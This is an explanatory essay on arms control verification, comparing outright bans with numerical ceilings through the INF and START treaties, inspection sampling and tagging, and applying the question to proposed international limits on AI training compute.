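# Are Outright Bans Easier to Verify than Numerical Ceilings? Missile Treaties and Limits on AI Training

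## What does it mean to verify a ban or a ceiling?

Arms control agreements restrict weapons in two main ways. A category ban allows none of a defined kind of object or activity, while a numerical ceiling allows it up to an agreed amount. For a given type of missile, inspectors have to satisfy themselves that a country has none under a ban, or no more than, say, 100 under a ceiling.

Arms negotiators have often held that a complete ban is easier to verify than a numerical limit. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London verification research centre VERTIC, calls it "almost always easier to verify a complete ban" than to verify limits. Its example is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. People drafting agreements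 on artificial intelligence now face the same choice. A treaty could forbid the largest training runs (the long computations that produce an AI model), or it could give each country a quota of computing power. Whether a ban would be easier to verify for AI too depends on what inspectors can see and count in each case.

### Gathering evidence and judging it

Verification is how parties judge whether others are keeping an agreement. Official definitions differ little on this. The United Nations' *Verification in all its aspects* (2007), which a panel of government experts agreed on by consensus, describes verification as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations.

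Monitoring is a narrower task than verification. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Edward Ifft, a long-time US arms control official, describes monitoring as collecting data and verification as a judgment that political leaders make about the data. Allan Krass gives a fuller breakdown in *Verification*, a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Analysts first record something, then process and study the record, then decide whether the event was a violation. Officials then weigh how much it matters. Krass considers their response (a quiet complaint, a public accusation, retaliation, leaving the treaty) to be enforcement, which he excludes from verification.

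A dispute over a Siberian radar shows that countries can detect a facility and still argue for years about whether it violates a treaty. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required large early-warning radars to be on the periphery of a country's territory and face outward. In the early 1980s, US satellites detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inland. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and proposed a definition of "periphery" that would have made the site legal. It later admitted the violation. Podvig and Woolf (2019), who recount the case in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, conclude that compliance findings are nearly always a matter of judgment.

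Parties to nuclear treaties have relied on three main sources of evidence:

- **National technical means** are a state's own tools for watching another state from outside, such as satellites. Under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its missile silos for a set time, so that satellites could count the missiles.
- **A declaration** is a party's formal statement of what it has and where, which inspectors can check for discrepancies. New START, the US-Russian treaty in force from 2011 to February 2026, required each side to declare twice a year how many warheads sat on its deployed missiles, in total and at each base.
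- **An on-site inspection** is a visit by another party's or an international body's inspectors to a place that the agreement covers. At a New START missile base, the hosts declared the number of warheads on every deployed missile there. The visitors then picked one missile and counted.

The sources are more useful together. For example, an inspector who counts four warheads on a missile can compare that count with the country's declaration, and a mismatch may show that the country lied. Without a declaration, the inspector learns only how many warheads the missile carries.

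A declaration can be inaccurate or incomplete, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, tests declarations for both correctness and completeness. Counting at a declared base tests correctness. To test completeness, inspectors have to search for anything the country left off the list, without knowing where to look. If they find nothing, they may have missed the site, come on the wrong day, or interviewed the wrong people. Ifft calls this the familiar dilemma of being unable to prove a negative, and warns that anyone who takes it to extremes will never settle a compliance question.

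### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of mistakes. It can miss a violation, either because nobody notices the cheating or because somebody notices and explains it away. It can also raise a false alarm by mistaking something innocent for a violation. There were many false alarms during the Cold War. Ifft recalls people who were too ready to interpret earthquakes as nuclear explosions and pipeline fires as attempts to blind satellites.

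Reducing missed violations usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose satellites photograph 1,000 buildings, ten of which hide forbidden missiles, and analysts score each building by how suspicious it looks. If they flag anything slightly odd, they might catch nine of the ten but also flag 50 harmless warehouses. If they flag only the strongest cases, they might flag just five harmless warehouses but catch only five of the ten. SIPRI describes this trade-off as "unavoidable", since a monitoring system can suppress false alarms at any stage only by becoming less sensitive to real violations at that stage. Analysts can also keep the sensors highly sensitive and sort out the false alarms later, but this takes more skill and time.

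Better evidence, such as sharper pictures or a second source that fails for different reasons, would let the analysts catch more missiles and raise fewer false alarms over warehouses. But some quantities are hard to measure from outside. The 1979 SALT II treaty forbade modifications that changed a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can lift, by more than 5%. Krass suggests that the methods of the time might have established a change that small with only about 50% confidence.

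New START, for example, capped each side's deployed warheads at 1,550. Russia had not let inspectors in since 2022, and in 2023 it stopped sending data. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the United States was highly confident that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. It also judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. Officials would have risked a false alarm by declaring a breach, or missing a real breach by declaring compliance. They instead reported that they could not determine whether Russia had complied.

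By the department's own account, renewed inspections and declarations would have reduced the uncertainty about the exact number a good deal, but not eliminated it. Even in a good year, inspectors could check the warheads on at most ten missiles. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the suspicion came from national technical means. Monitoring from outside was therefore enough to raise the suspicion but not to resolve it.

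Verification is still useful. UNIDIR and VERTIC argue that even a modest chance of getting caught can deter a cheat, who never knows exactly how much the other side can see. They consider a verification system adequate if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other parties to act. A violation is militarily significant if it is large enough to change those parties' security.

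### Four kinds of rule

Bans and ceilings can each apply to objects or to activities, which gives four kinds of rule.

| | Ban | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **On an object** | INF missiles | START warheads; a quota of AI chips |
| **On an activity** | AI training runs above a stated size | A quota of computation for training |

The INF Treaty is the standard example of a ban on an object. Its first article obliged each party to eliminate its missiles of the defined ranges and "not have such systems thereafter" (Reagan Library, 1987). The START treaties put a ceiling on objects and had to specify what counted. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the 1991 treaty set a limit of 6,000 warheads and assigned a fixed number to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead, even though a bomber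 can carry 16 to 20.

Nuclear test bans restrict an activity. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, forbids nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. A training threshold ban also restricts an activity, since it forbids every AI training run above a stated size. One draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains such a ban. A ceiling on an activity works like a fishing quota, which allows everyone to fish, up to a set number of tonnes a year.

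A national compute quota is a ceiling on an object, like START's limit on warheads, if it limits the AI chips a country may have. If it limits the computation a country may use for training in a given period, it is a ceiling on an activity. Such quotas are also the least developed of these ideas. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements into categories, which include caps on chip production but not national compute quotas.

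A ban on AI training runs above a threshold is still a ban, though its number can make it look like a ceiling. The number only defines the forbidden category, just as ranges of 500 and 5,500 km defined the forbidden missiles in the 1987 INF Treaty. Similarly, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibited any nuclear weapon test above 150 kilotons but set no quota on the number of tests.

The difference between objects and activities matters at least as much for verification. A missile that inspectors miss still exists to be found later, whereas a training run ends and leaves no visible change in the chips that carried it out. Harack, Trager and colleagues find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state is computing, so watching from outside is of limited use for rules about computation. Chips are easier to control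 than data or algorithms because they are physical.

### Training, inference and the units of computing

An AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers by running large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjusting it. Inference is running a trained model, as happens when somebody uses a chatbot. Both consist mostly of simple arithmetic, which developers measure in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers use specialised processors called AI chips for both training and inference. Because chips differ in power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 800,000 TPUs, a type of AI chip, shipped in the third quarter of 2026, came to 2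 million H100-equivalents.

FLOP measure the size of a computation, and H100-equivalents measure the capacity to carry one out. Time connects them:

$$\text{FLOP} = \text{number of chips} \times \text{FLOP per second per chip} \times \text{seconds}$$

An H100 chip can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at a precision common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, it performs about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, which 1,000 such chips would reach in about 29 days and 10,000 in about three. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took around $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, which would take the 1,000 chips about four months. The same chips could run inference for those four months without breaking any rule about training.

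### What "easier" means

One rule is easier to verify than another if, for the same effort and intrusion into the other country's affairs, verifiers miss fewer breaches without raising more false alarms, or if they can do as well with fewer visits and less access to secrets. A rule can be easier to verify and still be a bad idea, or one that no government would sign. Switching off every AI chip would convincingly show that none of them was training a forbidden model, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects a complete shutdown as undesirable because the chips may be doing valuable work or supporting critical services.

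## Why would zero be easier to check than a number?

The argument goes back at least to *Arms inspection*, a survey in *International Conciliation* in which Finkelstein (1962) thought that total prohibitions would be easier to inspect than partial ones in most circumstances. Inspectors would have less trouble telling permitted weapons from prohibited ones. Finding a few weapons would also be clear evidence of a breach only if the agreement allowed none.

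Later writers agreed and added reasons. Krass, in his book for SIPRI, preferred total bans to limits for verification. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, noted that a ban also ends the training, testing and repair work that could otherwise disguise a secret deployment. Even people who prefer limits tend to accept that bans are easier to verify. Christopher Blair and Joshua Schwartz, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), recommended limits for future treaties because bans leave states less room to adapt, yet they agreed that verification is "substantially easier" when a weapon's mere existence is a violation. All of these writers inferred the advantage by reasoning, without measuring it.

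The argument combines five mechanisms:

1. One confirmed sighting of a banned object proves a breach.
2. Inspectors do not have to count a national total.
3. A cheat has no legal stock in which to conceal illegal weapons.
4. The agreement can also ban production, testing, crew training and support, so a cheat has more to hide.
5. Nobody has to argue over an estimate that falls close to a limit.

An agreement can have some of these advantages without the others.

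### Finding one missile or counting a hundred

Suppose a treaty bans a type of missile outright, and a country secretly keeps five of them at five of 200 possible sites. Inspectors visit 20 sites at random and always recognise a missile if one is there. The first missile escapes if it is at one of the 180 sites that the inspectors skip, which has a probability of 180/200. If it does escape, 179 of the other 199 sites are ones that the inspectors skip, so the second missile escapes with a probability of 179/199, and so on:

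$$P(\text{all five escape}) = \frac{180}{200} \times \frac{179}{199} \times \frac{178}{198} \times \frac{177}{197} \times \frac{176}{196} \approx 0.59$$

The inspectors therefore have about a 41% chance of finding at least one missile, which is enough to show a violation. They would have to visit 74 sites for a 90% chance. Alternatively, they could make five rounds of 20 visits, choosing the sites at random again each round, which would give them a 93% chance.

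Now suppose the treaty allows 100 missiles, which are identical, unmarked and movable. The country has 105, each at its own site. Inspectors who visit 20 sites will almost certainly find missiles, but any missile they find could be one of the legal ones. They will find 10.5 on average, compared with 10 if the country had kept to the limit. Chance typically shifts the count by about two in either direction, so the inspectors can learn almost nothing from the sample about whether there are five extra missiles.

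The inspectors could prove a breach by counting only if they saw more than 100 missiles at once. If 105 of the 200 sites held one missile each, they would have to be at about 192 sites at the same time to have a better-than-even chance of seeing that many.

Inspectors cannot reliably find a country's total by adding up the missiles they count at different sites on different dates. In an example from Fetter and Garwin, they find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The sum is 120, but some of the missiles may have moved between visits and been counted twice, so the country may never have had more than 100. Inspecting every site simultaneously would prevent double counting, but it would require a great many inspectors and escorts. It would also reveal where all the weapons were at one moment, which would help an attacker. Countries put missiles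 on trucks and trains so that nobody can locate all of them.

The 41% figure depends on two assumptions that favor the inspectors. One is that the country cannot predict or influence which sites they choose. Finkelstein noted that random sampling works well in factory quality control and food inspection, but that an arms inspector faces an opponent who may try to beat the sample. He cited a trick that the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described. If a treaty allows a limited number of visits a year, a country can create suspicious evidence at innocent sites until the inspectors have used up their visits, then cheat without risking an inspection until the next year.

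The other assumption is that the country lets the inspectors in. Krass took it as axiomatic that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Fetter and Garwin likewise expected a cheat to delay or refuse an inspection rather than risk the discovery of a "smoking gun". Inspectors who ask to visit a site where a missile is hidden are therefore more likely to be refused entry than to find it. A refusal is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than a missile. A single sighting that proves a violation may be more likely to come from a source the country cannot block, such as a satellite, a railway accident, or a citizen who reports the breach.

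### What a legal force hides

Under a ceiling, a country may keep some weapons, and this residual force provides an innocent explanation for most of what an observer might see. A missile on a road could be a legal one on its way to a repair depot, and a crew in training could belong to a legal unit. Under a ban, there are no legal missiles or units, so either sighting would indicate a violation.

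The weapons a ceiling allows can also make illegal ones more useful. Fetter and Garwin considered a country that trains with its legal tanks in peacetime and keeps extra tanks hidden until shortly before a war. Under a ban, a country could still hide tanks, but its soldiers would have no legal tanks of the same type to train with. They thought this difference might be decisive.

A ban can also forbid the activities that support the weapon. A cheat who wants a usable force then has to build a complete secret system for producing, storing, testing and repairing the weapons and training crews. More people have to know about the violation, and any of them may reveal it.

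Krass's discussion of the nuclear freeze, proposed in the early 1980s, indicates that much of the advantage comes from closing this supporting system. He judged that a total ban on producing, testing and deploying nuclear weapon systems would be highly verifiable with the satellites and other national means of the time, plus the kinds of cooperation countries had already accepted in other treaties. A more likely version of the freeze would have let each side replace and modernise its weapons as long as the numbers stayed constant. Factories and test sites would then have kept running, and new weapons would have kept arriving at bases. Krass judged that a freeze with such exceptions would be no easier to verify than other proposals to limit weapons.

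Sometimes the supporting activity is the only part that outsiders can easily observe. In the 1960s the United States developed missiles that carried several warheads, each with its own target. According to SIPRI, a ban on testing these missiles would have been simple to verify, but verifying deployment once they have been developed is extremely difficult, if possible at all.

But it is hard to decide how far back such a ban should reach. Finkelstein described a chain of steps towards a new weapon, from research and blueprints through prototypes, factory tooling and crew training to deployment. Inspecting the earlier steps gives more warning, but those steps are harder to define. The Soviet Union ended a moratorium on nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, after long preparation in secret. President Kennedy said the following year that inspections should protect against a repetition. Yet the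 United States never proposed a ban on preparations. Finkelstein attributed this to the difficulty of defining them and the more onerous inspections a ban would have required.

He suggested identifying the preparatory steps that are useful only for the forbidden weapon, or that are otherwise unmistakable evidence of an intention to cheat. He also thought that banning too many of these steps would make successful cheating more rewarding, because if every country had closed its laboratories and factories, the victim of a breach would need longer to catch up.

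A ban is not automatically easier to verify than a ceiling. Finkelstein noted in a footnote that people can still disagree about whether a missile ban covers components, launch sites, research or crew training. Negotiators have to write these things into the treaty if they want that advantage.

### Estimates close to a limit

Intelligence agencies often estimate a range. If the limit is 100 missiles and the estimate is 95 to 110, analysts cannot say whether the country has complied. The United States was in this position over Russia's warheads in 2024. Under a ban, an estimate of 5 to 20 would mean a breach, because every number in that range is above zero. An estimate of 0 to 15 would still leave compliance uncertain, but analysts would only need to know whether the country had any missiles at all, and a single sighting could settle that.

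A ban has the same trouble with estimates if observers have to measure its boundary. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side had to estimate whether the other's underground explosions exceeded 150 kilotons. According to the Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2018), the treaty went unratified for years because of doubts about whether anyone could verify it accurately, and in 1984 the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "likely" violated it. The two governments agreed in 1987 on a Joint Verification Experiment to break the impasse. Their dispute was about the size of known explosions, not the existence of hidden ones.

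### Turning a ceiling into a ban

Marking the permitted weapons can give a ceiling much of a ban's advantage in verification. Fetter and Garwin write that tags transform a numerical limit into "a ban on untagged items". In their proposal, the parties make exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and fix one to each permitted weapon, so any weapon without a valid tag is a violation.

In the earlier example, the country has 105 missiles and a limit of 100. There are only 100 tags, so five missiles have none. If those five are at five of the 200 sites, inspectors who visit 20 sites at random have a 41% chance of finding at least one untagged missile, the same as under the ban. The number of legal missiles no longer affects this chance.

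Fetter and Garwin worked out a similar case for missiles that move around a large deployment area. Suppose 100 untagged missiles are in the area, each inspection covers 1% of it, and inspectors have a 20% chance of locating any given missile within the part they search. Each missile then has a 0.2% chance of discovery per inspection. With four inspections a year for two years, the chance of finding at least one is

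$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.20)^{100 \times 8} \approx 80\%$$

and this holds "no matter how many missiles were allowed under the agreement."

How well tagging works depends heavily on whether the cheat can copy the tags. *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin, 1990) compares two kinds of tag in a case where a country is limited to 20,000 tanks at 50 sites and secretly exceeds the limit by 10%. In the cheap version, each tank has a number painted on its side, and the cheat paints duplicate numbers on the extra tanks. Inspectors visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks there. They can prove a breach only by finding both tanks that share a number, so their chance is about 1.4% each week and takes about a year to reach 50%. If the tags are impossible to copy, inspectors need to find only one tank without a genuine tag. Roughly one tank in eleven lacks one, so checking about 40 tanks in one inspection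 at one site gives them a 98% chance of proving the breach.

A copy-proof tag can be simple. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, developed one that covers a serial number with glitter paint. Under light from several angles, the paint reflects a pattern that nobody can reproduce, and a camera and computer compare it with the original record. The tag also has to stay with its weapon. Fetter and Garwin warned against tagging a tank's fender, since a cheat could unbolt the fender and reuse it to move one tank after another to a secret warehouse. A tag on the turret is better, because a limit on turrets is nearly the same as a limit on tanks.

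Tags can also reveal too much. A radio beacon on every missile would make counting easy, but it would also let an attacker's missiles home in on the signal. Owners of nuclear warheads may object to attaching anything to the weapons, for safety as well as secrecy. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revives an idea from Sandia called the Buddy Tag, which is kept apart from its warhead. At short notice, inspectors visit and check that there is one tag for each warhead.

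Declared sites work in a similar way. If a country has to list every site where it keeps its missiles, a missile anywhere else is a breach, and a satellite may spot it without reading a tag. Suppose the country in the example declares 40 of the 200 sites and hides its five extra missiles among the other 160. Inspectors can concentrate their 20 visits on those 160, which raises their chance of finding one from 41% to 49%. But the country could instead put the extra missiles at declared sites, among the legal ones. To catch that, inspectors need either tags or a declared number of missiles for each site on a given day, which they can check by counting.

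The United States proposed something similar in its 1962 outline for general disarmament. Each country would divide itself into zones and declare the forces in each. Other countries would choose which zones to inspect, and the host would then give the exact locations of its forces there. Inspectors would check that the declared forces were present and that there were no others, while other measures prevented undeclared movements across the zone's borders. This would have let inspectors check part of a country without worrying that weapons had been moved to another part.

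Harack and colleagues recommend declarations for AI agreements for much the same reason: inspectors need only find a discrepancy with what a country declared, instead of reconstructing everything it has. The START arms treaty combined declarations with tagging and counting rules.

So with tags and declarations, a single sighting can prove a violation, as it can under a ban, and inspectors don't need to count every missile. Uncertain estimates also matter less, since a missile without a tag is illegal whether the country has 101 missiles or 150. Tags and declarations do less to stop a country from using legal factories, test ranges and training grounds to hide or support illegal missiles, because those sites keep operating. Inspectors can put tag readers at the gates of known factories and repair depots, so the country would have to build and repair untagged missiles elsewhere in secret. But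 crews trained on legal missiles can still operate illegal ones, and a factory that makes permitted missiles could make more if the country abandoned the treaty.

### Nobody can prove that nothing is hidden

Under a total ban, inspectors still have to prove that there are no missiles. In the 200-site example, inspectors who make 20 random visits miss all five missiles 59% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that there are none. It does give a rough upper bound on the violation. If 27 sites had missiles, the inspectors would miss all of them only about 5% of the time, so they can be fairly confident that the true number is lower than 27. To rule out even one missile, they would have to search all 200 sites, be sure that nothing moved between them in the meantime, and know that there were no other sites.

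Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can easily show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that it lacks one it may have to provide a great deal of varied evidence. For example, it might credibly account for what one team of researchers is doing, but it would find it very hard to show that no other team is doing forbidden work elsewhere.

They describe three ways verifiers cope. Verifiers can check the limited number of concrete claims a country has made in its declarations, look for omissions from those declarations, or track a scarce input that the forbidden activity needs. If a country has made 300 rocket motors of a certain kind and inspectors can account for 290, at most ten are available for secret missiles. Tracking an input fails if the country has a secret source of it, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge in the case of AI chips.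 But known production does leave the country with less money and fewer skilled people for secret production.

US officials accepted that the INF Treaty could not prove absence either. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* lists inspectors' rights to count Soviet missiles, watch their destruction and return to former bases at short notice, but states that these rights did not guarantee that the Soviet Union had no missile hidden on its territory.

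This limit applies to verification in general, so it doesn't favour ceilings. "No more than 100" is also a claim about absence, since it means that there is no 101st missile hidden in a warehouse. Tags don't help inspectors find that warehouse, as Fetter and Garwin pointed out. Under a ceiling, inspectors have to search for hidden missiles just as they would under a ban, and they also have to keep track of the legal ones. A few hidden missiles may matter more when the other side has none, but that affects how serious a breach is, not how hard it is to find.

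### When the argument holds

One sighting can prove a breach only if inspectors can recognise the forbidden object. Tanks are easy to recognise because they have no civilian use. Soldiers are harder, and identity tags cannot settle who counts as one if the definition is unclear. Fetter and Garwin imagined an inspector who stops a man in uniform with an automatic weapon and no identity tag, and learns that he is a policeman or a customs officer. If the man travels in ordinary clothes, with his weapon sent separately, the inspector may not notice him at all.

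The treaty must also not permit lookalikes, objects that inspectors cannot easily tell from the banned ones. Nuclear and conventional cruise missiles look nearly identical from outside. If a treaty banned only the nuclear ones, every sighting could be disputed, and the legal missiles would help hide the illegal ones, just as a residual force does. Lookalikes can weaken even a correct accusation. When the United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, it was vague about its evidence, and for a time it was unclear whether American officials had mistaken a permitted sea-launched missile for a banned ground-launched one. Blair and Schwartz think this made Russia's denials more credible.

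Finally, the object has to depend on a supporting system that outsiders can see and that has no permitted use. Long-range missiles meet this condition well because they need flight tests, which other countries can easily monitor, and an untested missile is much less useful to a cheat. Tanks meet it less well, since a tank can sit in a warehouse for years without anyone needing to bring it out. If the same factories, test ranges and crews also do permitted work, they keep running under a ban, and a cheat has little to hide besides the weapon.

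## What happened when the INF talks moved from 100 warheads to zero?

The INF negotiations come close to an experiment on this argument. From October 1986 to July 1987, American and Soviet diplomats worked on a treaty that would have let each side keep 100 warheads on its longer-range missiles. They then switched to a treaty that allowed none. The parties and the main missiles stayed the same, so the changes in U.S. demands give some idea of how much moving to zero changed verification.

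The fullest account is a secret staff history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Staples, the agency's executive secretary, circulated in *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988). The agency prepared the history for the Senate committee considering the treaty, so it had a reason to present the outcome as a success.

### A ceiling of 100 warheads

The dispute began with the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile with three nuclear warheads and a range of 5,000 km, first deployed in 1977. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe while offering to negotiate. In November 1981, Reagan proposed that both countries give up all their missiles of this kind worldwide. The Soviet Union rejected this "zero option" for years.

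At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed in principle on a ceiling instead. Each side could keep 100 warheads on missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, but none in Europe. The Soviet warheads would be in Soviet Asia, on 33 SS-20s, and the American ones on US territory. Missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km would also be limited, but the two sides had yet to settle those limits.

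On 12 March 1987 the United States presented its verification terms for this ceiling:

- Each side would name the areas and facilities where it kept the missiles, and could not keep them anywhere else.
- Both sides would exchange detailed data on the missiles, their equipment and their support facilities, and keep the data up to date.
- Inspectors would check the destruction, dismantling or conversion of surplus missiles.
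- Inspectors could visit declared facilities at short notice, and would monitor them continuously.
- Inspectors could also visit suspect sites at short notice, meaning other places where missiles might be.
- Neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means or hide missiles from them. Each would broadcast engineering measurements from its flight tests, without encryption.

Some of these terms followed from the 100 warheads that each side would keep. A country allowed to keep SS-20s needs to fire one occasionally to check that they still work, and it may need to build replacements. The treaty therefore could not ban flight tests or production, and the United States had to propose ways to monitor both.

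The two governments disagreed widely about which suspect sites should be open to inspection. By June the United States wanted mandatory inspections, up to a quota, of any facility either party owned or operated where longer-range missiles might be. The Soviet Union wanted access to American military bases in every third country. It also wanted to inspect any site in the areas of Western Europe where the American missiles were deployed, whoever owned it.

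### The case for giving up the last 100

In Moscow that April, American officials argued to the Soviet side that eliminating the last 100 warheads would simplify the difficult verification issues, according to the ACDA history. George Shultz, the secretary of state, discussed the subject again on 11 May with Alexander Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation to the Mission*, Shultz was personally impressed by how much the remaining missiles mattered for verification, and he expected this to affect any American debate about ratifying the treaty.

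Maynard Glitman, the chief US negotiator on these missiles, gave the same reasoning in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. The US side had worked out technical methods to make sure that the next missile it saw was not the 101st, and it would need none of them if the limit were zero.

Japanese and Chinese diplomats also used this argument when they pressed the Soviet Union to accept a global zero, recalls Edward Rowny, then one of Reagan's arms control advisers, in *Engineer Memoirs*. They said Reagan would have trouble getting a treaty ratified if it allowed some missiles, because zero was easier to verify than another number. They played down their own interest in getting rid of missiles that could hit their countries. They also pointed out that the Soviet Union could move its mobile missiles from Asia to within range of Europe.

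Gorbachev accepted zero in an interview with an Indonesian newspaper on 22 July 1987. He also agreed to give up the shorter-range missiles, an outcome that negotiators called "double zero". That afternoon the White House spokesman, Fitzwater, welcomed the news and added that eliminating the longer-range missiles worldwide "would facilitate verification as well" (*Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater*, 1987). Shultz later used the same argument to explain why the treaty would be easier to verify than the planned limit of about 6,000 long-range warheads on each side (Los Angeles Times, *Verification--With Strategic Arms, Job Gets Tougher*, 1987).

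Those who argued that zero would be easier to verify had other reasons to want it. Reagan had proposed zero in 1981, more than five years before his negotiators presented inspection terms for a ceiling of 100. Japan and China wanted the SS-20s gone. Their statements are good evidence that governments found the argument plausible and useful in bargaining, but weak evidence that it was correct. The treaty drafts are more informative because the United States had to decide in them which inspections it could do without.

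### What zero changed in the drafts

The most direct effect of moving to zero was that the treaty could ban making and testing the missiles. According to the ACDA history, such bans were out of the question as long as both sides expected to keep some.

Agreeing on zero was not quite enough to make a complete ban on production and flight tests possible. The Soviet Union wanted five years to destroy its missiles, and a country that relies on part of its force for that long has to keep testing it. The ban became possible only as the two sides converged on three years.

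To protect the ban on tests, American negotiators at first opposed the Soviet side's plan to destroy many of the missiles by launching them. Data from the launches could help a country keep a secret force reliable. Under the compromise, each side could launch up to 100 of its longer-range missiles in the first six months, and the missiles could transmit only the data required for range safety. Each side could also burn any number of rocket stages on the ground, but without measuring instruments.

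The move to zero also ended a US plan to convert missiles. Under the ceiling, the United States had wanted the right to turn its Pershing IIs, ballistic missiles based in West Germany, into a shorter-range version called the Pershing IB. It gave this up after July, partly because the Soviet side had made that a condition of accepting zero. Both countries now had to destroy everything the ban covered. If conversion had been allowed, Soviet inspectors would have had to distinguish a banned missile from a legal one built from its parts.

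With no legal production left to count, continuous monitoring at factory gates no longer seemed essential to the United States. (It returned in October, because a Soviet factory at Votkinsk also assembled a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage.)

On 14 September the United States presented a new draft. According to the ACDA history, the move to zero had made it possible to simplify the verification terms. That same day, Reagan (1987), in *Statement on the Proposed Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, promised "the most stringent verification regime of any arms control agreement in history." Both descriptions can be true, since the new terms could be simpler than the March terms and still go well beyond those of any earlier treaty.

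### Why the United States dropped suspect sites

The United States also dropped its demand to inspect suspect sites throughout the Soviet Union. This was probably the biggest cut in its verification demands, but the move to zero explains it less well than it explains the other cuts.

The White House argued that moving to zero reduced the need for inspections because, once the Soviet Union had agreed to scrap all the missiles, there would be no factories or operating launch sites left to inspect (*Time*, 1987). That is a reasonable argument for fewer visits to known factories and bases. But suspect-site inspections were meant to find missiles hidden elsewhere, and a ban does not make those any easier to find. On 5 August, two weeks after Gorbachev had accepted zero, Reagan's national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, told reporters that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" the Soviet Union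 might have (*In Focus*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1987).

Domestic concerns better explain why the United States settled for less than "anywhere, anytime" inspections. Any right to inspect would be mutual, so Soviet inspectors could have demanded entry to sensitive American sites and private property. According to the ACDA history, the government weighed that risk against the benefits after July and decided that more limited inspections served its interests better. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies had resisted "anywhere, anytime" inspections. A Pentagon official told the magazine that the thought of Soviet inspectors walking through an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall."

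Time also reported that some hard-liners had seen the demand as a way to make the Soviet Union reject a treaty. But the Soviet Union was becoming more willing to accept inspections. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev met Shultz in April 1987 and offered a more comprehensive inspection regime than the United States was prepared to accept. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed very strict inspections of missile sites, factories and chemical weapons installations. American negotiators eased their own demands soon afterwards.

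Zero may still have helped. Hidden missiles are less useful to a country that cannot hold flight tests and has no legal missiles for its crews to practise on, so the United States could perhaps accept a slightly higher risk of missing a few, though the ACDA history does not give this reason. Some conservatives did not think the risk was acceptable. James Hackett of the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, complained that the new terms "do not guarantee that the Soviets won't cheat."

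The same domestic worries may have influenced the change on factory monitoring. Carlucci said the intelligence agencies were divided over allowing Soviet inspectors into American production plants. One plan under consideration would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. A government with those worries would have welcomed the argument that a limit of zero made factory monitoring unnecessary.

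### The treaty in practice

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it came into force on 1 June 1988. The two sides had by then exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles, launchers and support equipment, together with photographs and site diagrams. They updated the figures every six months and notified each other when they moved or destroyed missiles. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, describes five kinds of inspection:

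| Inspection | What inspectors checked | When |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Whether the contents of each declared site matched the data | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | The destruction of missiles, launchers and equipment | As each side destroyed them |
| Close-out | Whether a base or facility had stopped all banned activity | Within 60 days of its scheduled elimination |
| Short-notice | The number of missiles at a declared site, or their absence from a former one | 20 a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
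| Portal monitoring | Vehicles leaving one missile plant in each country | Continuously, for up to 13 years |

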